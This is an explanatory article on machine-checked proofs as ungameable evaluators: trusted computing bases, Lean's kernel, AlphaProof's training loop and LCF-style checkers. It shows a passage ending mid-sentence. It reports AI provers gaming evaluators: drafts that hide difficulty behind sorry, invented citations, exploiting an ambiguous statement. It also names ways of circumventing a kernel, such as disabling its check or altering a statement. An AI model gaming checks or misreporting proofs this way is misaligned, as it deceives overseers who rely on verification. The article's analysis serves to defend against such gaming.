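# Machine-checked proofs as evaluators that cannot be gamed: what the proof checker guarantees and what must still be trusted

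## Formal proofs, proof checkers and the trusted computing base

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking each step against fixed rules of logic. Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light are among the best known. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a compiler or a piece of cryptographic code meets its specification. In each system, a comparatively small component called the kernel accepts or rejects every proof.

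A proof checker is an evaluator in the same broad sense as an exam, a referee or a program's test suite. Most evaluators can be gamed, meaning that someone can get a pass for a result that lacks the property the evaluator should establish. For example, a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. A formal proof looks much harder to fake, because the checker goes through the complete argument instead of a sample of its consequences. How much harder depends on what the checker's users still have to trust.

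AI systems made this a practical matter in 2026. In September Anthropic announced an AI-written Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days to produce, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude and released about 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any human can digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. A day later the Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean expressed "full confidence" in the proof after running several checkers on it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm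 Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For now, people who believe the theorem do so mostly because programs accepted the proof.

### What makes a proof formal

An ordinary journal proof is written for expert readers, who are expected to fill in the steps it omits and judge whether it succeeds. Sometimes they cannot be sure. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* (Xataka, 2026) recounts that after four years of review, twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* were only "99%" certain of the proof. Hales then set out to have a machine check it. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, took about 20 work-years and produced some 500,000 lines.

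Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could in principle do this by hand, but the number of steps makes a computer necessary.

In a formal proof, whether a step is allowed depends only on the form of the symbols, not on their meaning or on how plausible the conclusion looks. For example, one rule of logic allows anyone who has proved *A* and "*A* implies *B*" to conclude *B*. To check a use of this rule, a program checks that the second expression consists of the first, an implication sign and the conclusion. A checker needs a list of such rules and a way to apply them, but no mathematical insight.

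Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A searcher could list every possible text in order of length and run the checker on each. If the statement has a proof, this procedure eventually finds it. If it has none, the procedure runs forever, and the searcher never learns that no proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. It follows that no computable formula can use a statement's length to set an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, since the searcher could stop at that limit and conclude that there is no proof. A short statement can therefore require a very long proof, and finding it can be arbitrarily hard.

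Checking a proof requires no guesswork, because the proof is finite and the checker tests each step against the rules. It can still take a lot of computing time when the proof is long or when single steps contain heavy calculation.

### One theorem from text to verdict

The Indian Express, in an article on AI and mathematics, illustrates the idea of proof with a fact that everyone knows: the sum of two even numbers is even. Trying examples suggests the pattern, and a proof shows why it must always hold. In Lean, a person or an AI model could write it like this:

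```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines contain the statement, which introduces two natural numbers, `m` and `n`, and two hypotheses. The hypothesis `hm` is the assumption that `m` is even, meaning that there is some `a` with `m = 2 * a`. The hypothesis `hn` is the same assumption for `n`. The claim comes after the last colon of the statement and is that there is some `c` with `m + n = 2 * c`.

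The remaining lines are the proof, written as a series of tactics, which are commands for building a proof piece by piece. Each `obtain` splits a hypothesis into a number and an equation about it. The `exact` line supplies `a + b` as the number `c` and uses `rw`, a tactic that rewrites one side of an equation into the other, to prove the necessary equation. The rewriting uses a library fact, `Nat.mul_add`, which states that 2 × (*a* + *b*) equals 2 × *a* + 2 × *b*.

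The kernel never sees this text. A much larger component, the elaborator, first translates what the user wrote into a minimal core language, as Lean's *Terms*, a chapter of the reference manual, explains. The translation fills in what human readers supply without noticing. The sign `+`, for example, can mean addition of natural numbers, of matrices or of anything else for which someone has defined it. In the core language `m + n` becomes

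```lean
@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) m n
```

which names the kinds of object on both sides, the kind of the result and the exact definition of addition. The elaborator also runs the tactics.

The kernel receives a proof term to check, which is a single expression that records the whole proof. An expression can be a proof because of its type, which is the kind of thing the expression is. The number 3 has type `Nat`, and a function that takes a natural number and returns true or false has type `Nat → Bool`. If a programmer gives this function a piece of text, the types do not match, and the compiler can report the mistake before the program runs. Lean's *The Type System* suggests thinking of types as sets and of terms as their elements.

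Lean and Rocq treat statements in the same way. Each statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a term of that type. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence. It makes proofs into programs of a sort:

- A proof of "*A* implies *B*" is a function that turns any proof of *A* into a proof of *B*.
- A proof of "every number *n* has property *P*" is a function that takes a number and returns a proof that this number has the property.
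- A proof of "some number has property *P*" is a pair, made of a number and a proof that it has the property.

A statement with no proof is a type with no terms. The theorem about even numbers is the type of a function that takes two numbers, `m` and `n`, along with a proof that `m` is even and a proof that `n` is even, and returns a proof that `m + n` is even. The function below omits the details that the elaborator fills in. The tactics build a longer term that does the same thing.

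```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b)
        (Eq.trans (congr (congrArg HAdd.hAdd ha) hb)
                  (Eq.symm (Nat.mul_add 2 a b)))))
```

The kernel works out the type of this term from the innermost expressions outward. The expression that begins with `congr` combines the equations for `m` and `n`, so its type is the statement `m + n = 2 * a + 2 * b`. The expression that begins with `Eq.symm` is the library fact read from right to left, `2 * a + 2 * b = 2 * (a + b)`. `Eq.trans` joins two equations if the right side of the first matches the left side of the second, as it does here, and the result is `m + n = 2 * (a + b)`. `Exists.intro` takes a number, here `a + b`, and a proof that it has the required property, which is the equation just derived. The two uses of `Exists.elim` obtain `a`, `b` and their equations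 from the hypotheses. Finally, the kernel checks that the type of the whole function agrees with the statement of the theorem, and accepts the proof. Later proofs can then cite `even_add_even` by name.

If the proof had given `a` as the witness instead of `a + b`, `Exists.intro` would have required a proof of `m + n = 2 * a`. The term would have supplied a proof of `m + n = 2 * (a + b)`, so the kernel would have rejected it. The kernel would also reject the term if a bug in `rw` produced a wrong equation. According to the Lean reference manual, bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system as a whole, because each tactic has to produce a term that the kernel checks. Rocq's *Core language* chapter describes the same division between tactics and kernel, with a kernel that is simply a type checker.

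HOL Light and Isabelle achieve the same result as Lean by different methods. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of software verification, covers proof assistants that produce proof objects which a small kernel can verify. It excludes tools such as the constraint solver Z3 and the program verifier Dafny, which do not meet that condition.

### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. In terms of types, declaring an axiom means asserting that a type has a term without giving one.

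Lean's mathematical library rests on three axioms: `propext` (two statements that imply each other are equal), `Quot.sound` (when a construction groups related objects together, related objects become equal) and `Classical.choice` (given only that a type has a term, one may obtain such a term). Whether they are safe is a question about the logic, not the checker. Not every theorem needs them. Colboubrani (2025) collects examples on the Lean community's chat forum, including a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 that uses no axioms and other small theorems that use one or all three.

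Lean's `#print axioms` command lists the axioms a result depends on, directly or through anything it cites. The Lean manual demonstrates it on a function `nextOdd`, which returns 5 for both 4 and 5, together with a proof that the output is always odd. The command lists all three standard axioms, although the function does only elementary arithmetic, because the tactics that built the proof introduced them.

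Users can add their own axioms, and the kernel does not reject bad ones. If someone declares 0 = 1 as an axiom, the kernel will accept a proof of any statement, as its rules require. An accepted proof therefore establishes its theorem only relative to the axioms it uses.

The placeholder `sorry` is a special case of this. Authors working on a long proof normally write `sorry` in place of steps they have not yet proved, so that they can continue with the rest. Lean implements `sorry` with an additional axiom, `sorryAx`, which provides a term of any type and therefore a proof of any statement. A file that uses `sorry` to "prove" 2 + 2 = 5 compiles, though Lean prints a warning and `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`. Anyone who looks only for error messages can mistake such a file for a finished proof, so even the most casual check should include the list of axioms. According to Xataka, the proof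 of the Riemann Hypothesis uses only the three standard axioms.

### The trusted computing base

What remains to be trusted is called the trusted computing base, a term from operating system security. The term is usually attributed to Rushby (1981), *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, but it appears at least as early as Nibaldi (1979), *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, a report written at the research organisation MITRE for the US Department of Defense. Nibaldi defined it as "the totality of access control mechanisms for an operating system", which are the mechanisms that keep one user of a shared computer from reading or changing another user's data.

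Rushby explains that a security kernel was meant to put all the security-critical software in one place, so that if engineers could prove the kernel secure, the rest of the software would not matter for security. In practice, designers exempted some programs from the kernel's rules. Rushby's example is the program that manages a shared printer. It ran at the highest security classification so that it could read everybody's print files, but the kernel's rules then forbade it to delete files of a lower classification after printing them. Rushby argued that once a system contains such exemptions, a proof about the kernel is not enough, and one has to verify the "trusted computing base", meaning the kernel together with all the exempted programs.

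The trusted computing base of a checked proof is everything whose failure could cause a false result to be accepted. Nibaldi set three requirements for the trusted part of an operating system, and they apply to proof assistants with little change. The trusted part must mediate every access, so in a proof assistant no theorem may enter the record without passing the kernel. It must protect itself from interference, so no other code may alter the kernel or its record. People must also be able to verify it, so Nibaldi recommended leaving out everything not strictly related to security. Keeping a proof assistant's kernel small follows this advice.

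Lean also allows exemptions of Rushby's kind. Its debugging option `debug.skipKernelTC` switches off the kernel's check, and Lean's guide to validating proofs gives this option as an example of code that clearly serves only to circumvent the system. Anyone who receives a proof from a stranger has to make sure it contains no such code.

The parts of the example about even numbers sort as follows.

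| Part | Trusted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The author of the proof, human or AI | No | The kernel checks the result, whoever wrote it |
| The tactics `obtain`, `exact` and `rw` | No | A wrong step gives a term of the wrong type |
| The elaborator, in building the proof | No | Same reason |
| The elaborator, in translating the statement | Yes, unless someone inspects the translation | A wrong translation gives a valid proof of a different theorem |
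| The proof of `Nat.mul_add` in the library | No | It passed the kernel as well |
| The definitions of `Nat`, `+`, `*` and `∃` | Yes | They fix what the statement means |
| The rules of the logic and the axioms | Yes | The kernel applies them without judging them |
| The kernel program | Yes | A bug could let a false statement through |
| The compiler, operating system and processor that run the kernel | Yes | They could corrupt its work or its answer |

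The elaborator both builds the proof and translates the statement. Its mistakes in building the proof are harmless because the kernel checks the result, but the kernel cannot catch a mistranslated statement because it has no access to what the author meant. For example, Lean's syntax is extensible, so a file could redefine `+` to stand for some other operation. The text of `even_add_even` would look the same, and the kernel could correctly accept a proof of something else. Lean's guide notes that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not whether it is the intended statement.

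## Why searching for proofs cannot game a sound checker

Gaming an evaluator means getting it to accept a submission that lacks the property acceptance is meant to establish. Such a submission is a false accept. Gaming can be deliberate, as when a student copies the answers to an exam, but it doesn't have to be. An optimisation program games its tests if it happens to find a faulty sorting routine that passes them all.

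The formal statement determines what a proof checker can establish. Suppose the statement about a sorting routine is "for every input list, the numbers in the output are in ascending order". Ascending order is then a covered property, meaning one that the proved statement expresses. The statement doesn't require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, or the routine to finish within a second, so a proof covers neither property. A routine that always returns an empty list would satisfy the statement, since an empty list has no numbers out of order.

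### The guarantee and why it holds

A submission to a proof checker consists of a statement *s* and a proof *p*. If the logic and the checker are both sound, the following holds:

> For every statement *s* and every submitted proof *p*, if the checker accepts (*s*, *p*), then *s* is true.

The axioms are true, and each rule of a sound logic leads from true statements only to true statements. Every step of an accepted proof is therefore true, including the last one, which is *s*. In Lean's nested proof terms, the same reasoning applies from the innermost expressions outward.

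This argument holds regardless of who wrote the candidate *p* or why. The candidate could be a careful mathematician's proof, a string of random characters, or a file from an attacker who has spent a year reading the checker's source code. A sound checker has no false accepts, so an optimiser cannot find one, even if it tries a trillion candidates and learns from every rejection.

With a sound checker, a weak search misses true results but cannot produce false ones. The checker may reject a proof of a true statement because the proof has a gap or needs too much memory, and some true statements have no proof in the logic.

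Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Trace-Tree Magmas*. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Certain equations hold in some infinite magma but in no finite magma with more than one element. An infinite magma has no finite multiplication table, and spot checks cannot show that an equation holds for all its elements. The researchers wrote a Python program that proposes a rule for the operation and then generates a Lean proof that the equation always holds. Nobody has to trust the Python code, because Lean's kernel rejects a wrong rule or a defective proof. The program found infinite examples for 28 of the 96 equations on a public list of equations with no known infinite example. As far as the researchers could establish, nobody had classified those 28 before. The answer is "unknown" for any equation where the program finds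 no proof that Lean accepts.

### Tests, reward models and human graders

Most evaluators check only a sample of cases or rely on an impression. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>, so even a trillion unit tests leave nearly all of them untried. A program that stores the expected answers to the tests and returns zero for everything else would pass them all.

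A learned reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements to score another model's outputs. It may agree with people on outputs like those in its training data, but nothing guarantees agreement elsewhere. Training a model to get high scores moves its outputs towards whatever the reward model rates highly, including outputs it overrates. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for formal mathematics, warns against treating scores and written critiques from learned models as evidence equal to a proof assistant's check.

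People make mistakes of both kinds. They read a sample closely and skim the rest, and a fluent argument can persuade them. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes one such mistake. ChatGPT had drafted a proof that relied on a certain map being injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The mathematicians used Aristotle, an automated prover from the company Harmonic, to produce Lean proofs of all their results. They noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's map was not injective, which confused them because the formal proof was already complete. They translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked. The human readers had missed the gap, but Aristotle could not have completed a Lean proof that contained it.

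*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus uses a learned evaluator alongside a proof checker. Language models write draft proofs in Lean, with `sorry` in place of the missing parts. Lean only passes or fails a proof, so it cannot rank unfinished drafts. Other language models therefore compare the drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system turns the comparisons into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

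The researchers then inspected the highest-rated drafts for a random sample of problems that the system had failed to solve. The drafts often moved the whole difficulty into one helper lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, then "proved" it with `sorry`. Explicit instructions in the prompt did not stop this. For several problems, the top drafts relied on invented lemmas presented as established results from the literature. These are not false accepts in the strict sense, because the raters were comparing drafts and not certifying finished proofs, but they suggest what a search produces when it selects for plausibility. The system could not have output any of these drafts as a solution, because it only outputs proofs without `sorry`.

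### How false accepts add up

A small error rate offers little protection against a large search. Suppose that an evaluator wrongly accepts a bad candidate with probability *r*, independently for each candidate. The chance of at least one false accept among *N* bad candidates is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>,

which is close to 1 − e<sup>−*rN*</sup> when *r* is small. With an error rate of one in a million, this gives:

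| Bad candidates tried | Chance of at least one false accept |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

To keep the risk under 1% over a trillion candidates, the error rate would have to be below about one in 100 trillion. When *r* is exactly zero, the risk is zero for every *N*.

Independent guessing is also the mildest case. An evaluator might wrongly accept any candidate with a certain pattern of 20 bits in a fixed place. A random candidate has the pattern with probability 1 in 1,048,576, so blind guessing takes about a million attempts on average. If the evaluator also returns a score that rises with every correct bit, a searcher can flip the bits one at a time and keep each flip that raises the score, which takes at most 21 evaluations. Real reward models are not this simple, but they return scores, and training works by raising those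 scores. Once training finds a false accept, it reinforces the behavior that produced it, so the same error recurs.

### Five premises

People who rely on an accepted proof usually want to know more than that a formal statement is true. They want to know that a device works, or that a conjecture holds in the sense in which mathematicians understand it. That conclusion rests on five premises:

1. The logic is sound, so that whatever it proves is true in the intended meaning.
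2. The checker program implements this logic and accepts only what the logic proves.
3. Somebody ran that program on the actual submission and reported its actual answer.
4. Somebody other than the prover fixed the statement, and it means what the people relying on it think it means.
5. The formal model behaves like the program, machine or environment that it stands for.

If the logic is sound, the checker is correct and the checker is run properly, then the formal statement is true whenever the checker accepts a proof of it. If the statement also means what people intended, then the claim they wanted to check is true of the model. If the model also matches the real system, the claim is true of that system too.

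A small example shows that each premise is necessary. A customer orders a routine that finds the midpoint of a range of list positions, and asks the supplier for a proof that the result never lies outside the range. The routine computes (*low* + *high*) / 2, rounded down. The statement to be proved is that for all natural numbers *low* and *high* with *low* ≤ *high*, the result lies between the two. This is true and easy to prove.

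A proof's acceptance by the checker shows that the statement is true only if the logic is sound. Contradictory rules, like the axiom 0 = 1, would allow a proof of any statement, including the false claim that a routine that returns *high* + 1 stays within the range.

A bug in the checker can have the same result even if the logic is fine. For instance, the program might skip a test that the rules require and accept a term of the wrong type. AI systems found errors in real proof checkers in 2026.

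The run can go wrong even if the logic and the checker are both sound. The supplier's file might switch off the kernel's check or print its own success message. The supplier might also deliver a routine that differs from the one in the proof.

If the supplier can edit the statement, it can add the assumption *high* < *low*. No two numbers satisfy both this and *low* ≤ *high*, so the claim then holds for any routine, because there is no case in which it could fail. This premise can also fail without cheating. If a customer forgets to state a requirement, a valid proof may not show that the routine meets it.

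The last premise fails if the routine runs on ordinary 32-bit integers. Natural numbers have no upper limit, but the largest signed 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. If *low* and *high* are both 1.5 billion, their sum exceeds this limit. On common hardware it wraps around to a negative number, and the routine returns −647,483,648. The proof is still valid, but it is about natural numbers, not 32-bit integers. Pure mathematics does not need this premise, because a theorem such as the Riemann Hypothesis would not describe a physical system.

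### Does this only move the problem?

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that it achieves little, because someone who cannot fool the checker will target the statement, the model or the way the checker is run, and so the gaming has only moved. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, mentions this as the most common accusation against verification, at least as it concerns whether a specification is what people want.

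Hickey's own project suggests that errors do move outside the proofs. Over five weeks, he directed a small group of AI agents that built a verified compiler, other system software and a chip design, which he submitted for manufacture. No human reviewed any proof. For two weeks of the mathematical work, he kept a numbered log of errors caught by the kernel and the agents' cross-checks, and the numbering reached 256. The errors included claims with the wrong scope, outdated citations and statements with type errors. No incorrect proof entered the record in that period, but the project's rules counted a proof as correct when the kernel accepted it, so this is not independent evidence that the kernel is sound. The log does show that many mistakes remained to be caught outside the proofs. These figures come from a single project by a specialist in formal methods and may not carry over to other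 teams.

The things that can fail with a proof checker are few and fixed, and people can inspect them: a set of rules, a program, a procedure for running it, a statement and sometimes a model. They stay the same while the search tries one candidate after another, so an auditor can finish checking them before the search begins. A reward model's false accepts, by contrast, are scattered over an enormous space of possible outputs. Nobody can list them, and repairing one leaves the others in place.

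This also changes how the risk grows with the number of candidates. Suppose a careful reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the kernel contains an exploitable error. Ten million candidates then carry at most a 1% risk from this source, because the number of candidates does not affect whether the error exists. With the evaluator that erred independently on one candidate in a million, the same search made a false accept almost certain. But an attacker can study a fixed kernel for as long as they like, and a single error in it may allow proofs of any statement. Against a strong search, it is prudent to assume that any exploitable error will be found and used.

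The reply is weakest for the formal statement, because one audit of the kernel covers every theorem checked with it, but each new statement needs its own reading. A famous conjecture may take a few lines on top of standard definitions, while the specification of a large program can take thousands. Hickey's partial remedy is to have the agents restate each specification in simpler terms, with a kernel-checked proof that the original implies the restatement. The restatement may leave out part of what the agents proved, but it cannot add anything they did not prove. The reader still has to decide whether the restatement is what they wanted.

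The sceptic is right that gaming remains possible, but if people have checked the fixed parts properly, it no longer gets easier with each additional candidate.

### AlphaProof: a Lean verdict as training reward

The argument matters most when the search is done by a system that learns. AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. DeepMind announced it in July 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

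Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof's training loop. A version of the company's Gemini model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into formal statements, 80 million of them according to a press release on Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove these statements in Lean. Each proof that Lean verified reinforced AlphaProof's language model, which could then attempt harder problems. The learning algorithm was AlphaZero, which had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

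According to Jiang and colleagues, AlphaProof combines a learned policy and a learned value estimate with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy proposes the next proof step, the value estimate rates how promising the resulting position is, and the search spends most of its effort on the branches that look best. The policy and the value estimate both come from a neural network and can be wrong. A wrong estimate can send the search down a branch that leads to no proof, but it cannot turn a failed proof into a successful one, because Lean checks whether each proof is valid.

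At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of the gold-medal threshold, and AlphaProof earned 21 of the 28. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. During the contest, AlphaProof generated variations of the problems and trained on its proofs of them until it found a full solution.

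In training, the reward was for valid proofs of the given formal statements, as checked by Lean, with nothing extra for other things people want from a prover, such as a faithful translation. If Gemini mistranslated a training problem, a proof of the wrong problem earned the same reward as a proof of the right one. This probably does limited harm in training, since the model still learns from a valid proof, though it may also learn to look for loopholes in bad translations. In the contest, where a mistranslation would have made a solution worthless, people translated the six problems by hand.

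Another is the discovery of the answer. One of the problems is to find all pairs (*a*, *b*) with a certain property, and the only such pair is (1, 1). Oliver Tacmon, a participant in Wieser's forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), pointed out that the formal proof confirms this answer without showing how anyone would arrive at it. He then found in the *Nature* paper that another model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had generated hundreds of candidate answers. Lean also doesn't check whether an answer is informative. If a prover could fill in the answer itself, it could write "all pairs with the required property", and Lean would accept the trivial proof that this is correct.

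A proof also doesn't have to be clear or novel to pass the checker, and passing once doesn't guarantee that it will pass in later versions. In the same thread, Timothy Chow copied one of AlphaProof's published proofs into a current version of Lean and got an error message, because a tactic the proof used had since changed. The theorem was still true, but the proof script depended on a particular version of the software.

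A pass-or-fail reward also makes learning slow, because a model that almost finishes a proof gets no more reward than one that writes nonsense. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that uses Lean to label each valid step and the earliest failure, so that partial attempts also earn reward. This gives the model more feedback, but the guarantee for complete proofs does not cover rewards for partial ones. A model could collect reward for valid steps that bring it no closer to the goal.

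### Provers after AlphaProof

Other systems have since matched or passed AlphaProof's result using Lean. At the 2025 Olympiad, Aristotle performed at gold-medal level and ByteDance's Seed Prover at silver-medal level, according to a history of Lean by the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language.

AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, uses Lean's proof checks mainly to guide and filter a search, and no longer to train the main model. In its simplest form, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a proof, Lean returns an error message, and the model tries again. The full version adds rated drafts and can call AlphaProof to fill in missing parts. It solved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a few hundred dollars each, not counting failed attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues later ran the simple version on those nine problems, and it solved them all but cost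 more on the hardest. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none of them.

The design addresses the fourth premise. Markers in the Lean file show which parts the system may change. These exclude the statement, except where the system has to supply a value such as "true" or "false". A validator then confirms that the proof compiles and that the system has not altered the statement in an unsafe way. The validator cannot check whether the statement matches the original problem, so experts compared the two for each solved problem. In two cases the system had only exploited an ambiguous use of the word "density", and it solved both problems again after the researchers corrected the wording.

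The team also had Gemini translate 492 open questions from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. To guard against bad translations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition produced the correct first few terms of its sequence. A wrong definition could still pass this test by matching only those terms, so people reviewed the results by hand. They counted 44 conjectures as correctly translated and newly proved.

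*h1* (2026) compares a later prover, h1, with AlphaProof Nexus on six of the Erdős statements and keeps the limits on what the prover may edit. On one of them, Erdős problem 125, every attempt by h1 ran into Lean's time limit, so the prover got no credit for that problem, whether or not any of its ideas were sound.

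## How the trusted core is kept small

People can audit a proof checker only if it is short enough to read, and programs that search for proofs are usually too long. A *gradfest poster* (2006) compares ACL2, an automated prover of about 200,000 lines, with a core checker of an estimated 1,500 lines of Lisp. The checker can be smaller because it only has to check that each step is correct, while ACL2 also has to find the steps.

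Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it in one of two ways. Some make theorems a protected kind of data that only the kernel can create. Others write out the whole proof for a small program to check.

### Theorems as protected data

Robin Milner and his collaborators developed the prover LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) at Stanford and Edinburgh in the early 1970s. Users could write their own proof-search programs, but no such program could create a theorem without proving it. The type system of ML, the programming language the group created for LCF, enforced this. Theorems were an abstract data type, so other code could create them only through the functions that one module provided.

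Here is a miniature version whose logic has only variables, implication and two rules. It is written in OCaml, a descendant of ML and the language HOL Light is written in.

```ocaml
module Kernel : sig
  type formula = Var of string | Imp of formula * formula
  type thm
  val weaken : formula -> formula -> thm
  val mp : thm -> thm -> thm
  val concl : thm -> formula
end = struct
  type formula = Var of string | Imp of formula * formula
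  type thm = Thm of formula
  let weaken a b = Thm (Imp (a, Imp (b, a)))
  let mp (Thm p) (Thm a) =
    match p with
    | Imp (x, y) when x = a -> Thm y
    | _ -> failwith "rule does not apply"
  let concl (Thm a) = a
end
```

The rule `weaken` produces the theorem "*A* implies that *B* implies *A*" for any *A* and *B*. The rule `mp` derives *B* from *A* and "*A* implies *B*". The function `concl` only returns a theorem's statement.

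The first half of the module, up to `end = struct`, lists what the rest of the program may use. It includes the type `thm` but not the constructor `Thm`, so the compiler rejects any program that uses `Thm (Var "nonsense")` outside the module. Every value of type `thm` therefore came from `weaken` or `mp`.

Users can still add rules of their own:

```ocaml
let add_premise c t =
  Kernel.mp (Kernel.weaken (Kernel.concl t) c) t
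```

Given a theorem *T*, this function uses `weaken` to get "*T* implies that *C* implies *T*", and then `mp` to get "*C* implies *T*". A mistake in the function may make it fail or return some other theorem, but that theorem will still be valid. Harrison writes in *HOL Light* that the LCF approach lets users add new inference rules without compromising soundness.

A value of type `thm` is a token showing that the kernel has accepted a statement. As *Stateless HOL* (2011) points out, nobody keeps track of the tokens, so a statement stays proved once a user has the token for it. Such a kernel must therefore not let users redefine a symbol that existing theorems mention.

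The protection depends on the programming language. A compiler bug could break it, and OCaml deliberately includes a function, `Obj.magic`, that relabels a value of any type as a value of any other. A user could call this function to pass off an unproved formula as a theorem.

### Proof objects and the de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn took the other route with Automath, which he began in 1967. It was a language for writing complete mathematical theories in a form that a program could check. By 1976 L. S. van Benthem Jutting had translated all of Edmund Landau's textbook *Foundations of Analysis* into it. The de Bruijn criterion requires a proof assistant to produce proof objects that a small checker can verify.

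In the miniature logic, a proof object records which rule the author used at each step:

```ocaml
type proof =
  | Weaken of formula * formula
  | MP of proof * proof

let rec check = function
  | Weaken (a, b) -> Imp (a, Imp (b, a))
  | MP (p, q) ->
      match check p with
      | Imp (x, y) when x = check q -> y
      | _ -> failwith "rule does not apply"
```

The type `proof` is unprotected, so anyone can construct a nonsensical proof object. Such an object is harmless because `check` either determines what it proves or fails. Lean's proof terms are objects of this kind, but in a far richer logic.

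Both versions use the same rules but leave an auditor with different things to check. When an LCF-style session ends, its theorems disappear from memory, leaving only the script that produced them, which an auditor has to rerun with the same tactics. A proof object can be stored in a file, and an auditor can check it years later with a program that shares no code with the original prover. One of AlphaProof's published proofs stopped working because a tactic had changed. Checking a stored proof term, together with the definitions and library proofs it uses, would not have required running that tactic.

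The price is size. An LCF-style kernel can forget each step after checking it, while a proof object keeps them all.

The two designs can also be combined. An LCF-style kernel can record each rule it applies, and Ringer and colleagues count HOL Light and Isabelle among the systems that meet the de Bruijn criterion. But developers often treated proof recording as an extra. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey of 16 theorem-proving systems, in which relatively few could export proofs for independent checking, and those generally gained the feature late.

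### How large the checkers are

Published sizes are hard to compare, because people count different things.

| Program | Size in lines | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light kernel | 396 | OCaml code without blank lines and comments |
| Rocq kernel | about 18,000 | Unclear, since the kernel has no sharp boundary |
| Lean kernel | about 20,000 | A rough estimate, again without a sharp boundary |
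| Separate checkers for Lean | 6,000 to 8,000 | Complete programs, including code for printing terms readably |

The figure for HOL Light is the best supported. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* gives about 400 lines, and *Safe, Fast, Concurrent Proof Checking for the lambda-Pi Calculus Modulo Rewriting* (2021) gives 396. A programmer's notes page, *HOL Light*, explains that the count of 396 excludes 128 blank lines and 148 lines of comments in a version from 2016. The whole file is thus about 670 lines long, which agrees with the 671 lines of Debian's *fusion.ml* (2012). None of these counts includes the parser, the code that displays theorems or the OCaml compiler.

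The Lean figures come from Floris van Doorn, who posted them on the Lean community's chat forum in February 2025. He put a question mark after the 20,000 and said he was no great authority. He also believed that Lean's kernel was not designed to be as small as possible. For Rocq, someone asking a question in the forum thread *Coq trusted kernel code size* quotes 18,000 lines from a presentation. According to a reply, it has been harder to tell which code is trusted since the developers merged the kernel with Rocq's separate checker.

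Metamath, another system for formal mathematics, keeps its checker simple by using one basic operation, substituting expressions for variables. As a result, programmers have written short checkers for it in many languages.

A very low line count can also mean that other software does part of the work. The smallest checker in the 2021 comparison has 98 lines, but it leaves all parsing to the language λProlog, so anyone who relies on it must also trust an implementation of λProlog.

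### An attempt to build the smallest useful checker

Appel and colleagues built a checker for proof-carrying code and wanted to count everything that had to be trusted. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the sender of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. The sender may be an attacker, so a bug in the checker is a security hole.

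Their theorem concerned machine code for the Sparc processor. It said that the program never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a given range. They counted everything that a recipient has to trust, without blank lines and comments, and arrived at 2,668 lines:

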